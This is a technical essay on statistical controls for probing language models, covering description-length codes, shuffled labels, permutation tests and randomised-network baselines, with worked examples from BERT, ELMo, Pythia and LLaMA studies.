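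| Labels sent | A: bits per label | A: total bits | B: bits per label | B: total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 (uniform code) | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.90 | 90 |
| 201–500 | 0.30 | 90 | 0.70 | 210 |
| 501–1,000 | 0.25 | 125 | 0.40 | 200 |
| All | | 355 | | 600 |

The probe on A learns the pattern from the first 100 labels, while the probe on B needs several hundred. Accuracy after full training doesn't distinguish them, but the code length is 355 bits for A and 600 for B, compared with 1,000 for a uniform code.

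Some of those bits are unrelated to ease of extraction, because an ambiguous token adds bits however good the probe is. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models, subtracts n times the final model's average loss on test data. If both final probes in the example average a loss of 0.2 bits per label on new text, 155 bits remain for A and 400 for B. The remainder is also roughly zero when the labels are unrelated to the inputs, because there is nothing to learn, so a low value indicates easy extraction only if the final loss is also low.

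Voita and Titov also use a *variational code*, which charges for the weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Here α is a probability distribution over the weights θ that the sender and receiver agree on in advance, and β is the distribution learned in training. Weights that need little precision take few bits to send. Their version of this code also removes units from the probe during training, so the researcher can see how large a probe the task required.

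### ELMo's layers measured in bits

Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech and control labels. The probe is an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a setting that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity. Layer 0 consists of ELMo's word vectors. Accuracy is in per cent and the online code in thousands of bits (kilobits):

| Representation | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: control | Code: real | Code: control |
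|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random control labels than on the real ones, but the random labels take far more bits to send because the probe has to learn them word by word. The variational code gives similar results. On layer 1, it cut the probe's two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real labels, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

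For the real labels, the code is shorter on layer 1 than on layer 2. Code length therefore ranks layer 1 above layer 2, as accuracy does, while selectivity ranks layer 2 higher. But this doesn't refute Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that layer 1 does better because word identity is easier to access there. The control code supports their suspicion, since it grows from 302 to 515 to 717 kilobits as word identity becomes harder to use. A probe that recognises words easily also needs fewer examples to learn their real tags, so easy access to word identity shortens the real code too. A shortcut in the dataset would also shorten the code, and a simple enough shortcut would make it very short.

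Voita and Titov argue that description length is more stable than accuracy. Their best evidence comes from probes trained with five different seeds. Layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 with one seed (97.48% to 97.31%) but lower accuracy with another (97.38% to 97.48%). The two layers' description lengths were clearly different with every seed.

Their evidence from ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units, is more mixed. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for the control labels in eight settings and for the real labels in the other two, while the code was always shorter for the real labels. But accuracy ranked the three layers in the same order in all ten settings, as code length did. The length of the code for the control labels also varied a lot, from 477 to 790 kilobits on layer 1, compared with 87 to 96 for the real labels, so the size of the gap between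 real and control labels still depends on the probe.

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a partly randomised model, in which random orthonormal matrices replace all the weights above the word vectors. (Such a matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length.) They used seven "edge probing" tasks, whose datasets have biases of their own, in which the probe labels a stretch of text or the relation between two stretches. These are the results for layer 1, again in per cent and kilobits of online code:

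| Task | Accuracy: trained | Accuracy: random | Code: word vectors | Code: random | Code: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Constituents | 86.4 | 77.6 | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Dependencies | 94.0 | 90.3 | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Named entities | 95.0 | 93.5 | 40 | 35 | 27 |
| Semantic roles | 91.9 | 84.4 | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| Coreference | 92.9 | 90.7 | 60 | 65 | 51 |
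| Semantic relations | 75.2 | 69.1 | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 |

For part of speech, the random network is only 2.1 points less accurate, but its code is 53% longer. Code length therefore separates the trained network from the random one more clearly than accuracy does. However, the random layers achieve much of the improvement over the word vectors just by mixing in the surrounding words. For part of speech, they save 168 kilobits, which is 62% of the 270 that the trained layer saves.

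For constituents (phrases such as noun phrases), the random layers' share of the saving is only 12% with the online code, but 53% with the variational code. Voita and Titov say that the two codes agree, which holds for most of the rankings but not for magnitudes like these. In one case, layer 2 on coreference, the variational code is even longer for the trained network (56.8 kilobits) than for the random one (54.3). Voita and Titov also give only one figure for each random network, so we can't tell how much it would change with different random weights.

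### Bayesian evidence

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, score a representation and its probe together by their *model evidence*. This is the probability of the labels y, averaged over all the weights θ that the probe might have had before training:

p(y | R, P) = ∫ p(y | R, θ) p(θ | P) dθ

P stands for the probe's architecture and the prior distribution of its weights. If the probe is too simple, the labels are improbable under any weights. If it is too flexible, some weights fit the labels well but most don't, so the labels' average probability is also low. Immer and colleagues calculate the evidence for linear probes and for MLPs with one or two hidden layers, adjust the weight decay, and take the highest evidence for each representation.

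The evidence is closely related to the online code. It is the probability of all the labels, which is the product of each label's probability given the ones before it. So −log₂ of the evidence is the code length for a probe that updates its distribution over the weights after every label. The practical difference is that Immer and colleagues choose the best probe for each representation, while Voita and Titov use the same one for every layer.

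Immer and colleagues found that random representations never had higher evidence than pretrained ones across 28 tasks. They present this as a solution to the puzzle that random representations sometimes match trained ones in accuracy. But that puzzle was largely about untrained networks, which preserve their input, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved for decoder-only models. Immer and colleagues instead tested a fresh random vector for every token, which contains nothing about the word or the sentence. Their result therefore doesn't show how a trained network and its untrained copy would rank by evidence.

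Their comparison of BERT with fastText is more informative. FastText had higher evidence for tense and for every word-level task in Turkish, which is consistent with Pimentel and colleagues' Turkish results, where it also beat BERT. Turkish words often have long chains of suffixes, and fastText builds its vectors from parts of words. BERT did better on case in the other five languages and on dependency labels in all six. The best probe for the word-level tasks usually had a hidden layer. On German part of speech, even a linear probe overfitted without enough weight decay, so linear probes also need to be checked for overfitting.

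### What each side would have a paper report

Hewitt and Liang would report each probe's accuracy on the real and control tasks, and choose one that is both accurate and selective. Pimentel and colleagues would report the entropy of the labels, the cross-entropy of the best probe from a wide search, the same figure for a named control function, and the gain in bits. Zhu and Rudzicz ask for either kind of control, as long as it is properly randomised.

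Voita and Titov would report code length instead of accuracy and skip the search for a good probe setting. Donoway and colleagues note that the online code depends on the training procedure and the order of the examples. A paper should therefore report both, along with the block boundaries. Immer and colleagues would report the evidence for each representation with its own best probe.

Researchers still use description length. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes both codes in its account of its probes. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) reports a compression score instead of accuracy, calculated as the uniform code length divided by the online code length. Compression scores need a baseline just as accuracy does. Even ELMo's random layers compress the part-of-speech labels by a factor of 38.5, compared with 58.8 for the trained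 layer.

The methods still lead to conflicting conclusions about ELMo's layers. Layer 1 is better for part of speech by code length, but layer 2 is better by selectivity. Pimentel and colleagues argue that if both layers give every token a unique vector, they hold the same information and the measured difference comes from imperfect probes. Each conclusion correctly answers a different question: how quickly a probe learns the tags, how much better it predicts them than arbitrary labels for the same words, or how much information about them an ideal probe could recover. Researchers who call one layer "better" have to state which of these they mean.

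## Shuffled labels in language-model probes of 2026

When researchers probe for a property of whole texts, they usually shuffle the labels instead of building a control task. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, shuffled the labels when they probed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, for emotions. They took 4,000 short descriptions of situations, 400 for each of ten emotions such as loneliness, fury and gratitude, and averaged the model's activations over the tokens of each description. They then trained a linear probe to predict the emotion from these averages. They chose the layer by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on one part of the training data and scores on the rest, and tested the chosen probe once on 800 held-out descriptions.

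| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0 |
| Probe with shuffled training labels | 10.6 |
| Nearest class average, chosen layer | 52.1 |
| Linear probe on the token embeddings | 54.5 |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 54.6 |
| Sparse linear probe, layer 11 | 60.9 |
| Linear probe, layer 11 | 63.6 |

The probe beats shuffled labels by 53 points but beats TF-IDF, which counts the words in each description and gives rare words more weight, by only 9. Many descriptions name the feeling outright. One of the "grateful" examples contains "I'm so thankful", and an "afraid" one begins "I was scared". A classifier can use these words without seeing the model's activations, and the shuffled-label control can't detect this or any other shortcut. The probe on the token embeddings, which reads an average of context-free word vectors, does about as well as TF-IDF. That leaves about nine points, or 72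 of the 800 test descriptions, for whatever the next eleven layers add by combining words.

For some pairs of emotions, the probe does no better than word counts. It scores 60.3% at telling "afraid" from "terrified", while word counts score 61.4%. For "furious" and "grateful", the probe scores 98.0% and word counts 87.5%. Bollepally and colleagues report the word-count baseline next to chance in their abstract, so readers can immediately see that the probe's margin over word counts is smaller than its margin over chance. But they used a single random seed for the split, and one appendix still has a placeholder instead of a result, so the figures are best treated as provisional.

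### What a shuffle can detect

After a shuffle, the label of a held-out example has no connection with its activations or with anything in the training set. Whatever the probe predicts, it is right only by coincidence. If the probe gives label k to a share qₖ of the test examples, and pₖ is the share that carry this label, its expected accuracy is

Σₖ qₖ pₖ

With ten equally common labels, the expected score is 10%, whatever the probe does. With two labels, one of which covers 85% of the examples, a probe that always predicts the common label gets 85%, while a probe that predicts both labels in proportion gets 74.5%. Running the shuffle therefore also shows what chance accuracy is for unbalanced data. The formula doesn't include the probe's size, so a network with a million weights has the same expected score as a linear probe if both predict the labels at the same rates.

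The emotion study's accuracy of 10.6% with shuffled labels is consistent with guessing. It corresponds to 85 right answers out of 800, and guessing would give 80 on average, with a standard deviation of about 8.5.

A score clearly above chance on shuffled labels means that the procedure leaked information about the test labels to the probe. Suppose a researcher picks the 50 units that correlate best with the label across all the examples, and only then splits the data. With shuffled labels, some units will still correlate with them by accident, and the correlation will extend to the test set because the researcher used those examples to find the units. The control detects this fault only if the researcher shuffles the labels before selecting the units. Shuffling just before the final training step is too late, because the researcher has already used the real labels to select them.

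Shuffling the labels reveals text that appears in both the training set and the test set only if the copies share one shuffled label. The probe can then memorise that label in training and repeat it at test time, so the score rises. If the shuffle gives each copy its own label, the score stays at chance and the duplicate goes unnoticed.

Hewitt and Liang's control task uses this second mechanism on purpose, giving every occurrence of a word type the same random label, so high accuracy on it does not indicate a fault. They state the difference, but later summaries that mention only random labels on inputs leave out the shared label, which the control task depends on.

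### Why chance accuracy says little about a probe's capacity

This confusion leads researchers to read chance accuracy on shuffled labels as evidence that the probe is too simple to produce the result by itself. Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) come close to this reading in *Knowing Before Answering*. They study retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and puts them in the language model's prompt. Their linear probe reads the activations at the last token of the prompt and predicts whether the five documents answer the question, fail to answer it or contradict each other. Across 16 models, its accuracy ranges from 0.69 to 0.91. With shuffled labels, which they report for 13 of the models, it averages 0.332 with a standard deviation of 0.013. Random guessing among three classes on their 1,435 test examples would give almost the same mean and standard deviation. Huq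 and colleagues conclude that the probe depends on meaningful labels and isn't "simply separating arbitrary classes".

Yet linear probes can be very good at separating arbitrary classes on their training data. Thomas Cover worked out how good in 1965. Take N points in d dimensions, in "general position", which rules out coincidences such as three points on one line in a plane. There are 2ᴺ ways to give each point a yes or a no. The number of these that a flat boundary can separate is

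C(N, d) = 2 Σ (N−1 choose k), with k running from 0 to d

For the four corners of a square, N is 4 and d is 2, so C = 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. The two exceptions give diagonally opposite corners the same label. When N is at most d + 1, the sum contains every possible term and C = 2ᴺ, so a linear probe can fit any labels. The proportion of separable labellings then falls as points are added, reaching one half at N = 2(d + 1).

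Language-model probes often have so few training examples relative to the length of their vectors that a linear probe can fit almost any labelling. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes on 800 medical statements, each represented by a vector of 2,304 to 4,096 numbers. If those vectors are in general position, some linear probe gets all 800 right however the labels are shuffled, though the penalty on large weights that most researchers use may leave a few errors. The emotion probe had 3,200 training vectors of 3,072 numbers each, slightly more than d + 1. A random yes-or-no labelling of those vectors is still almost certain to be separable, because the chance doesn't fall to one half until there are 6,146 vectors.

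The same probe can therefore score 100% on its shuffled training labels and 50% on held-out examples. To measure how much the probe can memorise, a researcher should look at the training score or use a control task in which the labelled units recur.

### The best of many layers

Mishra and colleagues tested whether a probe can tell correct medical statements from wrong ones when the writing style changes. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and paired each with its right answer and one wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial. They trained a probe on every second layer of four language models, using the textbook-style statements from 400 questions, and tested each probe on the other 100 questions in all four styles. They reported the AUROC of the best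 layer, which they chose using the test statements.

In textbook style, these best-layer scores range from 0.733 to 0.802. Mishra and colleagues compare them with an AUROC of 0.488 for shuffled labels, averaged over all layers, which they take as confirmation that the probes respond to correctness. The like-for-like comparison is with the best-layer scores for shuffled labels, which are in an appendix. Those range from 0.497 to 0.622 across the 16 combinations of model and style, with a mean of 0.557, and 15 of the 16 are above 0.5.

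Reporting only the layer with the highest score is enough to raise a useless probe's AUROC above 0.5 on average. With 100 correct and 100 wrong statements in the test set, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of about 0.041. If a model had 14 probed layers with independent scores, the highest score would average about 0.57. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real effect should be somewhat smaller.

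The choice of comparison hardly matters for textbook style, where the highest shuffled score is 0.562. On clinical notes, which are full of abbreviations and sentence fragments, the four models score between 0.607 and 0.681 with real labels and between 0.546 and 0.612 with shuffled ones. Qwen2.5-7B scores 0.623 with real labels and 0.592 with shuffled ones. This comparison is uncertain because the appendix compares the shuffled scores with real-label scores of 0.71 to 0.77, which don't match the held-out results for clinical notes. The two groups of real-label scores may come from different test sets.

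To make the comparison fair, the researcher has to repeat the selection with every shuffle:

1. Shuffle the labels.
2. Retrain the probe at every layer.
3. Choose the best layer by the rule used for the real labels.
4. Record that layer's score.
5. Repeat many times.

The recorded scores form the *null distribution* for a best-layer result. Alternatively, researchers can choose the layer on separate data, as Bollepally and colleagues did. An ordinary shuffle at the chosen layer is then enough.

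Layer selection also affected the medical study's main finding. The AUROC drops by an average of 0.095 from textbook style to the other three styles when each style gets its own best layer. It drops by 0.160 when the best layer for textbook style is used for all four, as it would be in a detector applied to a style not seen in advance.

### The permutation p-value

A null distribution also gives a p-value. If the researcher runs B shuffles and b of them score at least as high as the real labels, then

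p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

With 99 shuffles, two of which match or beat the real score, p is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 3/100. Adding 1 to the top and bottom counts the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements. If the labels have nothing to do with the activations, the real arrangement is as likely as any other to score highest. Without the correction, a researcher could run a single shuffle, see it score lower and report p = 0.

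The number of shuffles determines the smallest possible p-value, which is 1/2 with one shuffle, 1/21 (about 0.048) with 20, and 0.001 with 999. Mishra and colleagues don't report a p-value or how many shuffles they ran, so readers can't judge whether the 0.03 gap for Qwen2.5-7B on clinical notes is larger than chance would produce. The emotion study gives one shuffled accuracy with no spread, but its 53-point gap is large enough not to need a p-value.

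He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, used 20 permutations and stated the floor. They studied Pythia-160M, a small open model with snapshots published from throughout its training. To choose its next token, a language model compares its final activation with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. He and colleagues probed these vectors for 35 word categories, such as nouns for animals, from the dictionary database WordNet. (The vectors are weights, not activations, but the same statistics apply.) The median balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy inside and outside the category, rose from 0.499 before training to 0.874 at the end.

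By step 512 of 143,000, 33 of the 35 categories scored above the 95th percentile of their shuffled-label scores, and all 35 did by step 1,000. If no category were readable, one or two of the 35 would still pass this 5% threshold by chance at any given snapshot. The overall result is therefore well supported, but a claim about any single category is weaker. Testing all 35 at once with the simplest correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, would require at least 699 permutations per category.

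### Shuffling when examples are related

He and colleagues sorted tokens into bins by features such as frequency, length and capitalisation, and shuffled labels only within each bin. If animal nouns tend to be rare lowercase words, the shuffled "animal" labels still fall on rare lowercase words. The probe can still exploit that tendency, and the null distribution includes the resulting accuracy. By the end of training, a typical category had to beat a threshold of about 0.60. An unrestricted shuffle would have centred the null distribution near 0.50 and made it easier to beat. Binning controls only for the features that the researcher includes.

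Shuffling labels one example at a time can also overstate significance when examples are related. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 sentences by ten authors, five of them native speakers of English, and probes for whether a sentence's author is a native speaker. The test set holds 400 sentences by four authors. If the probe mostly recognises an author's style, it will tend to get all of that author's sentences right or all of them wrong. Shuffling sentence by sentence treats the 400 sentences as independent and gives a null distribution with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so an accuracy of 75% looks highly significant. But that accuracy amounts to getting three of the four authors right, and random guessing would do at least that well 31% of the time. The researcher should instead shuffle the labels among authors, so that all the sentences by one author keep a common label.

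In the medical and retrieval datasets, by contrast, related examples always have different labels. Each medical question appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, and each retrieval question appears once in each of the three classes. A shuffle that preserves this design would swap labels only among versions of the same question.

Grouping matters for the split as well. In the word-category study, the vocabulary contains several forms of the same word, such as "dog" and "Dog", and 37% of the test tokens in the categories had another form in the training set. He and colleagues repeated the probes with all forms of a word on the same side of the split. The final median accuracy fell from 0.874 to 0.841. For one category, nouns for relations, it fell to exactly 0.5 at every snapshot, so the earlier success with that category had come entirely from words with forms on both sides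 of the split. The shuffle had not revealed this because it gave each form its own label, like the separately labelled duplicates described above. He and colleagues didn't rerun the shuffles with the new split.

Scores can also fall below chance, particularly in small balanced datasets. Suppose a dataset has ten positive and ten negative examples with no real signal, and four are held out at random. If three of the four are positive, the training set has seven positives and nine negatives. A probe that has learned only which label is more common will predict "negative" every time and get one of the four right. If only one example is held out, such a probe is always wrong, because removing an example makes its label the rarer one in the training set. Keeping the two labels equally common in both the training and held-out sets avoids this.

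Some low scores have no known cause. He et al. report an accuracy of 0.43 for a probe of subject-verb agreement on an untrained Pythia model and say their stored runs don't show why. With 2,000 independent sentences, noise would rarely move the score more than about 0.02 from 0.5, but these sentences share only 30 subject nouns, so they aren't independent and noise could move it further. A researcher who compares a probe only with a theoretical 0.5 would miss such low scores, which is one more reason to measure the null distribution.

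### Random labels together with a strong surface classifier

Even with these refinements, shuffling labels doesn't test for shortcuts. *Excess Separability*, the paper on benchmark contamination, describes an earlier probe by Liu and colleagues that separated texts a model had seen from texts it hadn't, with an AUROC of 0.698. The seen texts were older than the unseen ones, and Das and colleagues had shown that a classifier with no access to the model could separate such sets well by topic and style. The probe reached only 0.540 and 0.519 on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. In those tests, the seen and unseen texts came from the same dataset. Shuffled labels would have given about 0.5 in both settings, so that control couldn't have shown the difference between them.

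This is why *Excess Separability* requires the strongest possible surface classifier as well as random labels. It also retrains the probe for each permutation. In simulations without contamination, a test that used less compute by keeping the fitted probe and resampling only the questions gave false positives up to 9% of the time, compared with 2% for the permutation test.

Even that null distribution was too narrow. The method corrects for surface differences by subtracting a baseline estimated from placebo comparisons, and the permutations held that estimate fixed. Across other random splits, the estimate varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the null distribution. Including this variation raised the p-value of the paper's only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Leaving the choice of layer out of the shuffle is a similar mistake, because it also holds fixed a step that depends on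 the data.

The word "strongest" in the requirement also matters for the retrieval study, where word counts are probably not the strongest surface baseline. They reach an accuracy of only 0.356, barely better than shuffled labels, and so seem to explain almost none of the probes' advantage over shuffled labels. Huq and colleagues made each contradiction by copying the document with the answer and replacing the answer in the copy, so examples of this class contain two nearly identical documents. A linear classifier on word counts can't easily detect this, but a program that measured the overlap between documents probably could. If it found every contradiction and guessed between the other two classes, it would be right two thirds of the time, close to the 0.69 of the weakest probe but well below the 0.91 of the best.

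The medical study's probes may also have relied partly on a shortcut, the way Sonnet words right and wrong answers. When Mishra and colleagues applied their probes to MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, the mean AUROC fell from 0.776 to 0.561. It was 0.559 after Sonnet rewrote 100 of the questions in the style of MedQA without changing the answers. When Sonnet rewrote the answers too, it rose to 0.727. Training a text-only classifier on the same rewritten statements would test for this shortcut directly.

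## BERT and Pythia compared with a hundred randomised copies

Shuffling scrambles the labels without changing the network. The untrained-model baseline instead keeps the original labels and randomises the network's weights, so any accuracy its probe reaches can't come from the network's training.

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared what BiLSTMs learn about grammar from translation, language modelling and two other training tasks, with an untrained BiLSTM as the baseline. An MLP probe predicted parts of speech and "supertags", 1,327 finer labels that describe how a word can combine with its neighbours. With the full probing dataset of about 50,000 sentences, the untrained network came within 3 points of the best trained network on parts of speech and within 8 points on supertags.

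When Zhang and Bowman cut the probe's training data to 1%, the near-tie disappeared. The best trained network lost 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags, but the untrained network fell below every trained one, and even below a lookup table that gives each word its most frequent tag. They suspected that with plenty of data, the probe memorises combinations of neighbouring words along with their tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from a token's vector, choosing among about 1,000 words. Probes did better at this on the untrained network than on any trained one. The trained networks had kept less information about nearby words, yet their probes tagged more accurately, so those probes were probably relying on something other than memorised neighbours.

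Sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into one vector, gave a similar result. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, built three encoders that combine trained word vectors using only random weights, and compared them with two trained encoders on ten tasks such as sentiment and question type. The best random encoder trailed InferSent, which learned from labelled sentence pairs, by 1.7 points on average. It beat SkipThought, which took about a month to train, by 0.4 points. Part of that lead may come from SkipThought's older word vectors, and picking the best of three random encoders for each task also raises the random encoders' average slightly.

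Wieting and Kiela also found that the number of dimensions in a vector affects the score. Pooling the 300-dimensional word vectors gave 81.5% on question type. Multiplying them by a random matrix to get 4,096 dimensions before pooling raised this to 88.8%, close to the 90.8% of an InferSent model with vectors of the same size. A researcher who compares a large trained representation with small word vectors may therefore credit training with a gain that comes from the extra dimensions. An untrained copy of the same architecture avoids this problem because its vectors are the same size as the trained model's.

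### Why random weights keep the input readable

A network with random weights still starts from a fixed vector for each word, and random layers don't necessarily make that vector harder for a probe to decode.

Suppose a layer multiplies a word vector e by a random matrix W. If W has at least as many rows as columns, then almost certainly some matrix V undoes the multiplication, so that VWe = e. Any linear probe w on the original vector then has an exact counterpart on the new one:

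w·e = (Vᵀw)·(We)

The random layer has changed the direction that the probe must find, but the probe learns its direction from labelled data anyway.

Real layers also contain non-linear steps, which can make a property harder or easier to read. Wieting and Kiela cite Cover's result that points become easier to separate with a flat boundary when a non-linear function spreads them over more dimensions. Reservoir computing, an older branch of machine learning, builds on the same idea by feeding a signal into a fixed random network and training only a linear read-out at the end.

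Randomised copies of BERT and Pythia also keep information about the input words because each transformer block adds its output to the vector it received, so the original word vector remains part of the sum. Attention with small random weights spreads almost evenly over the available tokens, which mixes in a rough average of the surrounding words.

However, nothing in a fully random network makes the vectors for "dog" and "cat" similar. Training a probe on "dog" labelled as a noun doesn't help it classify "cat", so its training data must include most of the words it will be tested on. This would explain why Zhang and Bowman's untrained network did so badly when the probe was trained on 1% of the data. A study that uses only one training-set size can therefore make the untrained network look nearly as good as the trained one or far worse, depending on the size chosen.

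### The salmon and the test

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that finds an explanation in a network known to contain no relevant mechanism. In its opening example, the researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through a BERT with random weights. Some of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with positive or negative sentiment at p < 0.05, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. The researchers expect that correcting for multiple tests would remove the correlations,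 as it did for the salmon.

Unlike the salmon's brain, which received no information about the photographs, the random BERT receives the review, including words like "wonderful" and "awful", and passes them on in scrambled form. The probe therefore finds information that is really there, but it would be a mistake to attribute that information to BERT's training.

To guard against this mistake, the researchers test the trained network against many random ones:

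1. Train a probe on the trained network's activations and record its score.
2. Randomise the network's weights, train the same kind of probe and record its score.
3. Repeat step 2 with new random weights, for 100 copies in all.
4. Count the copies that score at least as high as the trained network.

The p-value is calculated as for shuffled labels, with randomised copies in place of shuffles, so the smallest possible value with 100 copies is 1/101, or about 0.0099. The null distribution now centres on the probe's typical score on a randomised network, which can be far above chance.

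With a hundred copies, no single layer's result can stay significant after correcting for tests on all 12 of BERT's layers, which would take at least 239 copies. As with shuffled labels, comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each copy requires fewer copies.

### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

The sentiment test used 1,000 IMDb sentences, averaged BERT's vectors over the tokens of each, and trained a linear probe at every layer. The probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from those on the 100 randomised copies. Someone who compared the probes only with guessing would have concluded that every layer of BERT had learned something about sentiment.

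This result doesn't show that the trained and random networks are equally good. An accuracy of around 80% on 1,000 sentences has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the random copies differ among themselves, so the test could miss a modest advantage. The trained network's advantage also grew towards the later layers, and a larger dataset might confirm it there. The tie is still surprising because the probing dataset was small, and small datasets had put Zhang and Bowman's untrained network at a disadvantage. Sentiment may be easier to learn from a few examples because a few common words are strong clues to it.

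The part-of-speech probes used 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a dataset of news text. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, as in earlier studies of BERT. The probes did well at every layer compared with always guessing the most common tag, but only the middle layers were significantly better than the randomised copies, and by a much smaller margin.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech, because much of that information is already available from the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. The test measures how much the trained network adds to what a random one provides. If a probe tags 90% of words correctly with either network, the difference is zero, but the trained network still contains the information and may well use it.

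In the third experiment, the researchers probed Pythia-160M for the latitude and longitude of places around the world, using a dataset by Gurnee and Tegmark. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each place name and scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that a probe predicts (0 for always guessing the average location, 1 for perfect predictions). This time they kept the trained embeddings in all 100 copies and randomised only the transformer blocks above them.

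The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, probably because they reflect regional patterns in place names, such as the many Central Asian names that end in "-stan" and the many Latin American names that begin with "San". Passing the embeddings through random blocks lowered R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones, and their final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random copies.

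A gap of 25 standard deviations clearly shows that the trained blocks differ from random ones, but not how large the difference is. If the copies had a standard deviation of 0.002, for example, the gap would be only 0.05 in R². The researchers also conclude that the model eventually encodes location beyond what the embeddings contain. To support this, a paper has to compare the trained layers with the embeddings as well as the random blocks, because the random blocks make location harder to read. A final layer with an R² of 0.43, for instance, would beat the random blocks' 0.38 but fall short of the embeddings' 0.45.

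### What to randomise

The BERT and Pythia experiments used different baselines. If the researchers had randomised Pythia's embeddings too, the null scores would probably have been much lower and the trained blocks would have seemed to contribute more, though the credit belonged to the embeddings. These are the main options:

| What the researcher randomises | What remains | What a higher score for the trained network suggests |
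|---|---|---|
| All weights, drawn as for a new network | Architecture, and a fixed vector for each token | Training made the property more readable |
| All weights, keeping each matrix's mean and variance | The above, plus the scale of the trained weights | Training did more than change the size of the weights |
| All weights except the embeddings | Trained word vectors | The trained upper layers do more with these vectors than random layers would |
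| The order of the numbers within each weight matrix | The exact values of the trained weights | The arrangement of the weights matters |
| Nothing, but goes back to the checkpoint saved before training | The starting point of this training run | This particular run made the property more readable |
| One block | All the other trained weights | That block contributes to the result |
| The input vectors, with fresh noise for every token | Trained weights, but no trace of the text | The score depends on the input |

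The last option is the closest equivalent to the dead salmon, because the network receives nothing that a probe could find. It should give chance performance, so a trained network that beats it has passed a very easy test. The initial checkpoint is convenient if it has been published, as Pythia's developers have done, but it is a single copy and can't show how much random networks vary.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists random rotations of the representation, but these are useless for a linear probe that the researcher retrains after the rotation. Rotating the probe's direction in the same way restores every prediction, so the score would be identical whether or not the network had learned anything. The usual penalty on large weights doesn't change this, since a rotation preserves length.

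*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these options for sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. A language model describes each feature from the texts that activate it, and a second step scores how well the description predicts where the feature is active. On Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, features from randomised networks often scored about as well as features from the trained ones, especially in the larger models. Only the fresh-noise control stayed near chance. Features from randomised networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, which made them easy to describe, while those from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues conclude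 that a high average score doesn't show that a feature reflects learned computation, but they don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks.

### Shuffled weights and the XOR of two features

A dispute on the forum LessWrong shows what a randomised copy can add to an argument. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had suggested that language models make XORs of yes-or-no features linearly readable, even when these have no obvious use. The XOR of two features is true when exactly one of them is true. Marks (2024) thought Shah's suggestion absurd and set out to refute it in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*

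Marks gave LLaMA-2-13B statements about the locations of cities. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". A linear probe had to detect whether a statement had exactly one of two features, beginning with "Alice:" and containing "not". If the activations held only those two features, the four combinations would form a square with matching labels on opposite corners. No flat boundary can separate those labels, so a linear probe could classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, for 75% accuracy. But the probe was almost perfect, so Marks conceded that Shah had been right.

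One explanation was that any large network mixes its inputs so thoroughly that the XOR of two features becomes readable by accident. To test this, Marks shuffled the numbers within LLaMA's weight matrices and reran the probes. The two features remained readable, as expected in a random network, but the probe for their XOR no longer exceeded 75% accuracy. Marks took this as evidence against the explanation.

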